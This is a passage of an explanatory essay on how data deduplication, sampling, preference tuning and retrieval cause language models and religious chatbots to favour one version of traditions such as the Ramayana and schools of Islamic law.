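FineWeb2 repeats this with 112 hash functions and arranges the results in 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one band. The eight numbers in a given band all match with probability *s*⁸, and no band matches with probability (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The probability that the program pairs the documents is therefore

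P = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

Suppose two versions of a text have the same length and differ in 1 word out of 100, at scattered points. The probability that all five words in a five-word sequence match is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Out of every 1,000 sequences, the versions share about 951, and each has about 49 of its own. Their similarity is 951 ÷ (951 + 49 + 49), or about 0.91, and the program is almost certain to pair them. If they differ in 5 words out of 100, the similarity falls to about 0.63 and the chance that the program pairs them falls to about 30%.

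| Words that differ, per 100 | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1% |

These figures are calculated from FineWeb2's settings rather than measured on a real collection. Based on them, the pipeline would probably merge slightly different recensions (edited forms of the same text) and keep free retellings. English translations of Valmiki and Kampan share very few five-word sequences, so the pipeline should keep both. FineWeb2 also searches for duplicates within one language at a time, so it never removes a Telugu telling as a duplicate of a Hindi one.

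### Small differences that matter

Duplicate removal can discard a small difference in wording that matters a great deal to believers. In the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, the angel greets Mary in Luke 1:28 with "Hail, O favored one". The Catholic edition has "Hail, full of grace", the wording behind the Hail Mary and an important text in Catholic teaching about her. The rest of the chapter, well over a thousand words, is nearly identical. FineWeb uses the same MinHash settings as FineWeb2, so if both chapters appeared in the same crawl, it would almost certainly keep only one greeting. However, FineWeb removes duplicates from each crawl separately, so another crawl might contribute the other greeting.

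Changes that occur together are even easier to miss. If 50 scattered words differ in a 1,000-word story, the chance of a match is about 30%. If those 50 words are all in one passage, such as a new ending, they change far fewer five-word sequences. The similarity is then about 0.90, and the program is almost certain to treat the two stories as copies, even if Sita returns to Rama in one ending and refuses to in the other.

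Whether duplicate removal keeps both the Hafs and Warsh readings of the Quran probably depends on how the program normalises the text. If it keeps all the diacritics, words that differ by a single vowel count as different, and the readings differ in pronunciation often enough that both might survive. If it removes the diacritics, many of these differences disappear, and the program is much more likely to treat the two readings as duplicates.

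The chance of a merger also depends on whether the method compares sequences of words or characters. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), Alrashed and Orabona also used 14 bands of 8, but they compared sequences of five characters and required an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. Suppose two versions differ by one letter in 5 of every 100 words, and a word takes up about six characters, including the space after it. The changes affect about 25 of 600 character sequences, so the similarity is about 0.92 and the versions would almost certainly be merged. With five-word sequences, the same pair had a 30% chance of being merged.

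Programs that remove duplicates usually choose which copy to keep without considering its merits. Alrashed and Orabona keep the first copy the program reads, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result. They also group documents in chains. If version A matches B and B matches C, they put all three in one group and keep only one, even if A and C are too different to match directly. A tradition with many intermediate versions could lose more of them this way than the table suggests.

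FineWeb2 removes duplicates before it applies its quality rules, which adds another risk. If the one copy it keeps comes from a page with short, unpunctuated lines, that copy may fail the rules, and the text disappears from the collection even though a better-formatted copy would have passed.

### When removing copies helps rarer versions

Duplicate removal also reduces the lead of the most copied version. If 5,000 sites carry the same translation of Valmiki and one site carries a translation of a Jain telling, the program keeps one copy of each, which in principle makes the two equal. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection called TxT360 that allows only one copy of any text across 14 curated sources and the web.

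Valmiki's version would keep much of its lead after duplicate removal, because the program treats each of the many summaries of his poem as a separate document. It also keeps sermons, school notes and travel pages that quote the same passage if the rest of their text differs. Duplicate removal therefore reduces the lead of a version that people copy word for word more than the lead of one that they constantly retell.

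Researchers could fairly easily test directly how processing changes the mix of versions. They could insert labelled copies of several recensions and retellings into FineWeb2's unfiltered data, run the published code and count how many copies of each version remain after every step. They could then train small models on the data from before and after processing, and prompt each model for each version by name.

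### Repeating documents

After removing copies, developers decide how often a model will see each remaining document. Many base this on the original number of copies, on the theory that people tend to copy good pages. TxT360's developers repeated a document three times if it had a few duplicates and ten times if it had more than a thousand. Under that scheme, the popular Valmiki translation regains a ten-to-one lead over the Jain telling.

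Penedo and colleagues thought this gave too much weight to the most copied pages. They checked what share of documents their quality rules removed at each level of duplication. In most of the languages they examined, the rules removed an unusually large share of pages with no duplicates and of pages with a great many. FineWeb2's scheme therefore includes documents from these two groups only once, and documents from the level with the lowest removal rate ten times. The Valmiki translation and the Jain telling might then appear once each, while a text with a moderate number of copies appears ten times. This scheme, too, improved test scores.

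*xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of small models from the software company Salesforce. It argues that developers should record how often a document occurs and then decide, separately and openly, how much weight to give that number. If a pipeline has removed every near-duplicate, developers who want to repeat a good document are "forced to replicate a single canonical version". Salesforce's pipeline keeps several near-duplicates from each group so that a model can see alternative wordings. The aim was more varied language, but the same method could preserve both versions of the angel's greeting to Mary.

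The pipeline still gives popular documents an advantage. It records how many crawls and websites each document appears in, and developers can use both numbers as signs of quality. Training also ends with a stage that uses only the highest-quality documents. A local telling posted briefly on one site would have low numbers for both and might be missing from that last stage.

### Agreement between collections

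Several teams have built collections of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text, each with its own filters. Alrashed and Orabona combined these collections and selected documents by a different kind of popularity, keeping those that appeared in at least two. They reasoned that a page kept by several teams is less likely to be rubbish that one team's filter missed. For Arabic, this left 47.9 million of 178.9 million documents. A model trained on these scored 0.161 on their tests, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single collection.

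The reasoning works best if the teams make different mistakes. But many of them start from Common Crawl and use similar rules, so a page of verse that fails one team's rules may well fail another's. A rare telling on a single website is also less likely to be found twice.

Alrashed and Orabona's results show that a document can be good even if only one team kept it. ArabicWeb24 was the best single collection, yet it overlapped very little with the others. After duplicates across collections were removed, 93.8% of its documents remained, compared with 53% to 65% for most of the rest. For a collection made from PDF files, the figure was 98.5%. They conclude that agreement is a sufficient sign of quality but not a necessary one. Scholarly editions and religious manuals often circulate as PDFs, so a developer who trained only on the matched Arabic documents would probably lose most of the PDF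 collection, where less common versions are most likely to appear.

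## How training turns many versions into one default answer

A model can learn a version of a story from its training text and still almost never give it. Someone who asks about the story usually gets one version, even if the model assigns a reasonable probability to several. How often the less common versions appear depends on the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities and on post-training, which changes those probabilities.

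### Sampling and temperature

Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that 70% of the relevant text in a model's training data includes Lakshmana's line, and that the model has learned this proportion exactly. Suppose also that users ask how Ravana reached Sita but don't say which telling they mean.

If the program samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, about 70 of every 100 users will read about the line and 30 will not. If it always gives the most likely answer, all 100 will read about it, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

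Many chatbots use a rule somewhere in between, which developers control with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the split at 70/30. At 0.5 the power is 2, so the share of answers with the line is

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.84,

a split of about 84/16. A temperature of 2 would bring the split closer to even, at about 60/40, but high temperatures also make a model likelier to pick a word that makes no sense.

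The example treats the choice between versions as a single fork, where the account either mentions the line or moves on to Ravana's arrival. Real models sample one token at a time rather than a whole version at once, and versions that differ in many places have many such forks. Once an answer has followed one telling for a few sentences, it is usually more likely to follow the same telling at the next fork.

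### Preference tuning

Most post-training includes some form of preference tuning. Raters compare answers to the same question, and developers use their choices to give each possible answer a reward, *r*, which is higher for answers that raters would prefer. They then adjust the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of this process is

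new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β),

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

If raters like both accounts of the abduction equally, both get the same reward and the split stays at 70/30. If the account with the line gets a reward that is higher by β, its weight relative to the other account grows by a factor of about 2.7 and the split becomes 86/14. In the training described so far, a version gains only if raters think it makes a better answer.

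*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters also favour text that feels familiar, whatever its other merits. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. The paper models this preference as a bonus of α × log *p*, where *p* is the probability the pretrained model gave the answer and α is the strength of the preference. This probability is a reasonable measure of familiarity because pretrained models assign high probability to conventional text.

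Putting the bonus into the formula multiplies the old probability by exp(α log *p* / β), which is the same as *p* to the power α/β. The new probability is therefore proportional to

*p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*₀/β),

where *r*₀ is the part of the reward that reflects the answer's real merits. If raters have any liking for familiar text, the power is above 1. It works like a temperature below 1, except that it is now part of the model and a user cannot switch it off. If α is three times β, the power is 4, and two equally good accounts of the abduction end up at

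0.7⁴ ÷ (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.2401 ÷ 0.2482 ≈ 0.97,

or about 97/3. No rater has to think that the account without the line is wrong, or even notice that the line is missing.

The sampling rule then applies to these new probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the split goes from 97/3 to about 99.9/0.1. Developers often also use a cut-off called top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. With that setting, the account without the line would never appear.

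### Evidence that raters like familiar text

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, using two pretrained models to measure how probable each response was. It estimates α, the weight of this probability in the helpfulness scores, at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero. A response that was one standard deviation more probable than the other had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness score.

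They also checked five smaller pretrained models against four preference datasets. Graders preferred the more probable response in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 was the grader in one dataset, so the tendency is not limited to human raters. This check is weaker because it did not match the responses on correctness, and good answers may be more probable.

Even the HelpSteer result has other possible explanations. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a pretrained model may assign higher probability to clear writing, so part of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for good writing. The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The power of 4 is therefore only an illustration,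 and these estimates don't give the real power for a religious story.

### Similar answers within and across models

If training sharpens probabilities in this way, a model should repeat itself when asked the same open question many times. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They ran more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

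At a temperature of 1, which does not sharpen the model's probabilities, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Someone who consults several chatbots for a second opinion about a tradition may therefore get the same version from each.

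*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity within a model was almost the same, at 0.805, but Schaeffer and colleagues interpret it differently. The original study compared its figure only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas as the baseline. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

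Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 new answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and many other images, such as a glacier and a candle, were rarer. In a set of answers from the original study, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. One answer dominated and many others were rare, which is much like having a default answer.

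Labelling the content is also better than comparing embeddings for studying versions of a tradition. Two accounts of Sita's abduction, one with Lakshmana's line and one without, share nearly all their characters and events, so their embeddings would be very similar even though they follow different tellings. A high similarity score would therefore not show that a model had settled on one version, and an important change could lower the score only slightly.

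Neither team had a good human comparison. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but dropped them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### Where in post-training variety disappears

Preference tuning is one stage of post-training, and other stages sometimes reduce the variety of a model's answers more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from every stage. They gave each copy 15 kinds of task, collected 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the meanings of the answers varied.

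Two lines of Olmo 3 started from the same pretrained model and went through the same three training stages with different data. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. The third was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each stage removed or restored.

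| Line of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

On prompts about contested values, the Think models' variety fell by 78%. The Think models lost most of their variety before preference tuning began. Their examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct models' examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this difference explains why the Think models lost more variety. If both teacher models default to the same version of a tradition, the student's training examples include hardly any other version, however varied its pretraining text was.

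Other copies of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of their variety on average. But in comparisons of short stories, judges preferred them to the pretrained model only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the two full training lines. Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

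### Post-training that keeps the spread

Fine-tuning can also restore variety if the examples are varied enough. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two independent model answers to the same question match, and divided it by the same chance for human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and a higher ratio means it repeats itself more. In the invented example, two accounts agree about the line 58% of the time when the split is 70/30 and 94% of the time when it is 97/3, so the ratio is about 1.6.

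One study tested four small chat models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after training on enough real survey responses. On programming problems, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64. Some models were at first more varied than people, and fine-tuning corrected those too. So language models don't have to give a narrow range of answers.

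However, this method needs a target. Survey researchers know how many people gave each response, but there is no agreed figure for how often an answer about Rama should follow Kampan. Weighting the tellings by their share of existing text, by their share of living devotees, or equally would give different targets.

Other methods change which answers a developer rewards or keeps. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on varied valid answers, DivPO keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. The first two seem better suited to traditions, because a reward for novelty could favour an invented telling over a genuine one that few people know.

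### Not knowing a version and not volunteering it

When a model never mentions Vimalasuri's Jain telling, it may have learned nothing about that version, or it may know it well but always give another. A researcher can distinguish these cases by asking a different question, but not by repeating the same open one.

*Verbalized Sampling* asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name a US state. The model answered "California" 95 times and gave the same other state the remaining five times. The paper then tried the method it is named after, which asks for several answers at once along with the probability of each. This time California came up 5 times in 100 and the model named 20 different states, so it had already learned the others.

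*Verbalized Sampling* reports results for 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers. Asking directly produced an average of 10% of the correct answers, asking for a list produced 64%, and asking for a list with probabilities produced 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. Most of the gain in coverage came from asking for a list, and a later retest suggests that the probabilities may not help at all. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked to give them all, up to a limit of 100, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

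Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve the problem just by changing how people use a finished model, which seems to conflict with these results. But the change they tested was stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, which restored no variety. They did not ask it for a list of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a model called Tulu scored 22.5% for variety before post-training. After preference tuning, it scored 5.3% when the researchers asked for one answer at a time and about 15% when they asked for several with probabilities, so it could still produce much of its earlier variety.

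A similar experiment could work for the Rama story. Researchers would ask who kills Ravana many times, in separate conversations, and record the default answer. They would then ask for a list of tellings that differ on this point, and after that ask who kills him in Vimalasuri's telling. The correct answer is Lakshmana, but a model that has learned only the usual story and guesses from it will answer Rama. If the model answers correctly but never mentions this version in reply to the open question, it has learned the version and leaves it out of its default answer. Researchers would also need to ask about a telling that does not exist, because some models will confidently describe one.

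A wrong answer to the named question is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the telling under another title or in another language. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language in which models reason brings out a broader range of cultural knowledge. Researchers should therefore repeat the question in Hindi, Tamil and other relevant languages before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge. With an open model such as Olmo 3, they could also test copies from before and after post-training to see whether the knowledge was already missing before post-training.

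If a model cannot produce a telling even when asked for it, the remedy is more text, either in training or through retrieval. If it produces the telling only when asked, a better prompt may be enough, and a developer can add one to the chatbot's standing instructions. Leaving the prompting to users would mostly help those who already know that other tellings exist.

### Answers that list several versions

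In the 70/30 example, each answer gives one version. A longer answer can give both, and training can make that kind of answer the default. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pretrained model is asked whether Lakshmana drew a line and answers "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 25% of the time, and "it depends on the telling" 15% of the time. If raters like the third answer enough that training multiplies its weight by 20, its probability rises to 78%. The probabilities are now more concentrated, but most users get a better account of the tradition.

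A preference for familiar text could undo this. If the old probabilities are also raised to the power of 4, "it depends" falls to 7% and a plain "yes" rises to 90%. The result depends on how highly raters value an answer that names several versions and how familiar such answers already are.

Some models offer several answers without being asked to. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 responses to a request for one metaphor about time offered a choice of several. Five of the 15 models produced nearly all of these responses, so models that share the same most common answer can still differ in how often they mention others.

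### When prestige outweighs frequency

The example also simplifies by applying one set of proportions to every question, when a model's probabilities depend on the question's wording and the kind of text the model is producing. A request for a bedtime story may bring out the popular account with the line, while a request for an encyclopaedia article leads the model to imitate reference works, which usually start with Valmiki. A version that is less common across the web can therefore be the default in a formal answer.

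LLMpedia, an online encyclopaedia written entirely by language models from memory, provides a small example. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3-70B each wrote an article called "Ramayana". The summary boxes in the DeepSeek and Llama articles name Valmiki as the author, while GPT-5-mini's has "attributed to Valmiki". All three give the language as Sanskrit. A box with one space for an author almost forces a single answer, so the full articles are more informative.

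DeepSeek's article is the broadest. It names the tellings of Tulsidas and Kampan, the Khmer *Reamker*, the Thai *Ramakien*, an Old Javanese poem and the work of Jain authors such as Vimalasuri. But its plot summary follows a single storyline and does not mention that any of these tellings change it. For example, it omits that Lakshmana kills Ravana in the Jain telling.

GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia article states that the Ramayana has multiple versions in many languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Thai. But it also calls Kampan and Tulsidas "redactors", or editors of an existing text, and describes later writers as adding regional layers to a core narrative. This is close to the view Ramanujan rejected, that all other tellings derive from one original.

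None of the three articles mentions Lakshmana's line, although it is among the best-known details of the story in India. The articles are short and leave out many episodes, so the omission may mean little, but it fits a default that follows Valmiki more than popular memory. Llama's LLMpedia article has the least about other tellings. It refers to translations into Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, but the only other literary telling it names is Tulsidas's, which it calls an adaptation. It also lists A. K. Ramanujan among the scholars who have studied the *Ramayana*, but omits his argument that Valmiki's is one telling among many.

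## How chatbots that look up sources choose an authority

When a chatbot looks up sources, the version of a tradition it gives a user depends more on which documents the developer lets it search, and how the search ranks them, than on the model's default answer.

### From a collection to an answer

The developer first chooses a collection, such as the archive of a website that publishes fatwas (Muslim jurists' answers to people's questions). A program cuts the documents into passages of a paragraph or two and computes an embedding for each. When a user asks something, the program computes an embedding for the question too and compares it with the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

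sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|),

which is 1 if the embeddings of the question *q* and the passage *p* point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The program gives the closest few passages to the model.

Each step of looking up sources can lead a chatbot to represent a tradition more narrowly. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) warns that datasets from a single fatwa site could create a "legal monoculture". Splitting documents into passages can separate a rule from the name of its school. If a legal manual names the Shafi'i school once at the start of a chapter and then lists thirty rules, most passages from that chapter will give a rule without the name. The system then ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so five passages that repeat one school's rule can all outrank the best passage from another. Finally, the model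 may omit the school's name from its answer even when the passages include it.

Suppose relevant passages from every school match the question equally well, so the few that the chatbot retrieves are in effect a random draw from a large collection. The chance that they all come from the main school is then that school's share of the collection raised to the power of the number of passages retrieved.

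| Main school's share of the collection | All of 3 passages | All of 5 passages | All of 12 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 54% |

Real searches may do worse than a random draw, since writers from one school share a vocabulary, and a question in that vocabulary can bring up many of their passages. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) tested searches on questions with several defensible answers and found that the top five documents did not cover the range of views. With the best combination of search program and collection, the top 100 documents covered every view for 83.1% of questions, and for those questions, covering every view took 17.8 documents on average. Taking more documents also brings in less relevant ones.

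*MULTI3IR* (2026) measures coverage as the share of perspectives for which the search found at least one supporting document. If four schools of law each have a different rule, five passages from one school score only 0.25, however relevant they are. The measure works only if somebody has already listed the perspectives.

### Fanar-Sadiq

Fanar-Sadiq is an Arabic and English system for questions about Islam, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar-Sadiq* that it was used about 1.9 million times in less than a year. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports that the large Islamic websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline have integrated it. A classifier first sorts each question into one of nine types, such as a request for a ruling, a Quran verse or an inheritance calculation, and each type has its own tool.

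The tool for rulings searches more than 50,000 documents, including the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), classical law books and modern fatwas. By default it passes on at most 12. It can require these to come from different sources, but twelve books by jurists of a single legal school, such as the Hanafi, would meet that requirement. The labels that Abbas and colleagues list for documents in the system's general search include author, category and language, but not legal school.

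The model's instructions require it to acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict, but "uncertainty" poorly describes many disagreements in Islamic law. A Hanafi ruling is no less certain for Hanafis because Shafi'is have a different one, so the user needs the names of both schools more than a warning about uncertainty. The developers concede that this diversity is hard to summarise without oversimplifying it.

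The inheritance calculator handles disagreement much better, showing the competing divisions side by side in disputed cases. For example, if a man leaves only a grandfather and a full brother, the grandfather takes everything under the main Hanafi rule, while most other Sunni jurists give each of them half. The calculator covers only Sunni law. The developers tested it on real cases from IslamWeb's fatwas, and a judge model rated its answers as matching the site's in 90.8% of them. A second run with a different set-up gave 84.5%. Since all the expected answers came from one site, the test does not show that the calculator gets every school's division right.

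Its calculator for zakat, the annual alms that Muslims owe if their wealth exceeds a minimum, automatically uses the lower of two figures for that minimum. Jurists disagree on whether to set it at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. If gold costs $100 a gram and silver $1, the minimum is $8,500 or $595, so someone with $2,000 in savings owes either nothing or $50. Some scholars prefer the lower figure because it brings in more money for the poor.

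All of this depends on the classifier, which correctly classified 90.1% of a sample of real questions. If it misclassifies an inheritance case as an ordinary request for a ruling, the user may not see the side-by-side divisions of the estate.

The system stores one Arabic text of the Quran and one English translation. It also detects Quran quotations in its answers and replaces them with the stored Arabic, which protects well against invented verses. The stored text is probably the Hafs reading, since its last thirtieth has 564 verses, which matches the numbering in Hafs copies. If so, the system could replace an accurate quotation from the Warsh reading with the Hafs wording.

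### FARSIQA

FARSIQA answers questions about Islam in Persian. Its developers, Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), list all its sources, which few developers do. The 735,000 documents come from eleven encyclopaedias and twelve question-and-answer sites, and are split into 1.7 million passages. A third of the passages come from one digital library in Qom, the centre of Shia learning in Iran. The encyclopaedias include WikiShia and a work on the Shia doctrine of the imams, and several of the other sites are named after individual ayatollahs. Each passage keeps the web address of its source, but the developers don't mention labelling passages by Islamic school.

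FARSIQA uses a model to split the question into as many as four narrower ones and keeps the best three passages for each. Another model discards irrelevant passages, and a third lists what the answer needs and requests another search if something is missing, up to three rounds. A judge model rated 74.3% of FARSIQA's answers correct, compared with 55.3% for a system that searched once.

This design is better at finding missing facts than missing views. If the checklist has an item for "the ruling", one school's ruling satisfies it. For example, the system's own instructions include the question of whether Islam permits horse meat and whether religious authorities discourage it. One sample passage, which cites Ayatollahs Sistani and Khamenei, explains that horse meat is lawful but disliked in Shia law. The instructions treat this passage as a direct answer to both parts of the question. It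 is one for a Shia reader, but Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists permit horse meat without discouraging it, and most Maliki jurists forbid it. The reader will know that the answer is specific to Shia law only if the model keeps the passage's reference to Shia law.

On disputed questions of theology, the instructions tell the model to present the views in the passages neutrally, but its answer can still leave out views that the search did not find. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli acknowledge that their sources are predominantly Shia, that the answers may reflect this, and that future versions should include more schools. The collection is a sensible choice for most users in Iran, but the developers aim to serve over 100 million Persian-speaking Muslims worldwide, and those in Afghanistan and Tajikistan are mostly Sunni.

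FARSIQA also skips the search for questions it classifies as obvious and answers them from the model's memory. One of the "obvious" questions in its test set is how many units of prayer a traveller performs. Shia and Hanafi law require travellers to shorten a four-unit prayer to two, while Shafi'i law lets them choose between two and four.

### Chatbots built on one teacher or one scripture

Some developers choose a single source on purpose. In *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, Mandikal (2024) built a chatbot from 765 hours of talks by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk who leads the Vedanta Society of New York. He teaches Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu philosophy in which the self and ultimate reality are one. The collection's roughly 25,000 passages, each 1,500 characters long, don't need lineage labels because they all come from one teacher, and rival views appear only as he describes them. Mandikal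 lists the reliance on one teacher as a limitation and says a broader system should add two other schools, Vishishtadvaita and Dvaita. Both draw on the same scriptures as Advaita, but Dvaita holds that God and the soul are eternally distinct.

Eight evaluators, three of them experts in Advaita, preferred the chatbot to the same model without retrieval 81% of the time. Ordinary embeddings sometimes confused Sanskrit terms, so Mandikal tried a second search that gave keywords 80% of the weight. On 25 questions, the experts' relevance rating for the retrieved passages rose from 0.59 to 0.82 out of 1. All three experts had close ties to the Vedanta Society, so they were good judges of whether an answer was faithful to its teaching, but their role was not to judge how a follower of Dvaita would see it.

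Other chatbots rely on scripture instead of a teacher. KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* reports that a team led by Kyoto University professor Seiji Kumagai trained BuddhaBot only on early Buddhist scriptures such as the *Suttanipata*. A later version adds ChatGPT. One group with access is in Bhutan, where Buddhists follow a Tibetan form of the religion that also relies on many later texts. A bot limited to the early scriptures leaves out much of what they study.

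On GitaGPT, avatars of the god Krishna give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, told the Associated Press that he trusts it because it rests on the word of God: "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" (*Need spiritual guidance?*, carried by ABC News, 2026). Many Hindus would share his trust in Krishna, but the Advaita, Vishishtadvaita and Dvaita commentaries on the Gita disagree about what Krishna means. In the same article, Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, argues that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it. On GitaGPT, the interpretation depends partly on which translation and commentary the model follows, and users can't tell that from the name.

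### Assistants that search the web

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search a far larger collection than any of these systems. They usually turn the user's question into search queries, retrieve pages and cite some of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four such services and used the Gini index to measure how evenly they spread their citations across websites. The index is 0 if every cited site is cited equally often and close to 1 if one site gets nearly all the citations. It was 0.68 for all four services together. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, at 0.648, followed by Gemini's at 0.595, Perplexity's at 0.563 and Copilot's at 0.492.

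A few sites receive a large share of the citations, but this is only indirect evidence about versions of a tradition, because one encyclopaedia article can describe four schools of law and forty websites can repeat the same ruling.

The kind of site also affects which sources a chatbot cites. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) summarises earlier audits, which found commercial and geographic biases, news citations concentrated on a few outlets, and a strong preference for independent coverage of a brand over the brand's own pages. If that preference extends to religion, an assistant might cite a newspaper's account of a small community before the community's own website. The audits also found that Google's Search, AI Overviews and Gemini draw on substantially different sources, so a user could get a different authority from each.

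Users can rarely find out why an assistant picked a site. According to *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), the selection is often a black box, and a page may not support the sentence that cites it. A Hanafi ruling could therefore appear beside a link to a Shafi'i site.

### What religious teachers say, and the case for a single source

Religious teachers who have spoken to reporters tend to accept these chatbots as reference tools but not as teachers. Sarvapriyananda told Religion News Service (republished in America Magazine) that a University of Texas system built on his own lectures, apparently Mandikal's or a successor, "performed very well" when he tried it. It could direct him to the video and the moment where he had said something. But he thinks that a guru must have lived the teaching, and that AI cannot transmit spirituality. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and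 engineer, said in the same report that a tool trained on Jewish texts could help people understand Jewish law, as long as they know it is artificial.

Rabbi Gilah Langner said in an Agence France-Presse report, carried by The Japan Times, that Jewish law has many interpretations and that Jews need other Jews to connect them to it. She acknowledged that an AI's answer might be very nuanced but thought it could still leave people isolated from a living tradition, an objection that a better collection of sources would not address.

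The best argument for a single-source chatbot is that it can state its source, and people can choose it for that reason. Shaykh AI, based on the teachings of the Sufi teacher Nurjan Mirahmadi, tells users that it draws only on his approved teachings and official resources, according to the Religion News Service report in America Magazine. Deccan Herald describes a rabbi named Fixler who played his congregation a sermon by "Rabbi Bot", a chatbot trained on his old sermons, and then told them the words were not his. Students of either man get what they came for and can check it with him. Catholics who want to know what their church teaches have a similar reason to use Magisterium AI, a chatbot trained on Catholic documents, because the Catholic Church claims the authority to settle doctrine.

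Mixing sources can also do harm. The Shafi'i school requires a man to wash again before prayer if he has touched his wife, and the Hanafi school requires it if he has bled enough for the blood to flow. Each school rejects the other's rule. A man who has both bled and touched his wife might combine the lenient half of each answer and pray without washing again, but his prayer would be invalid in both schools. Many jurists object to such mixing, and a chatbot that kept to one school would avoid it. An assistant that searches the whole web also has to favour some sources over others, usually without saying so.

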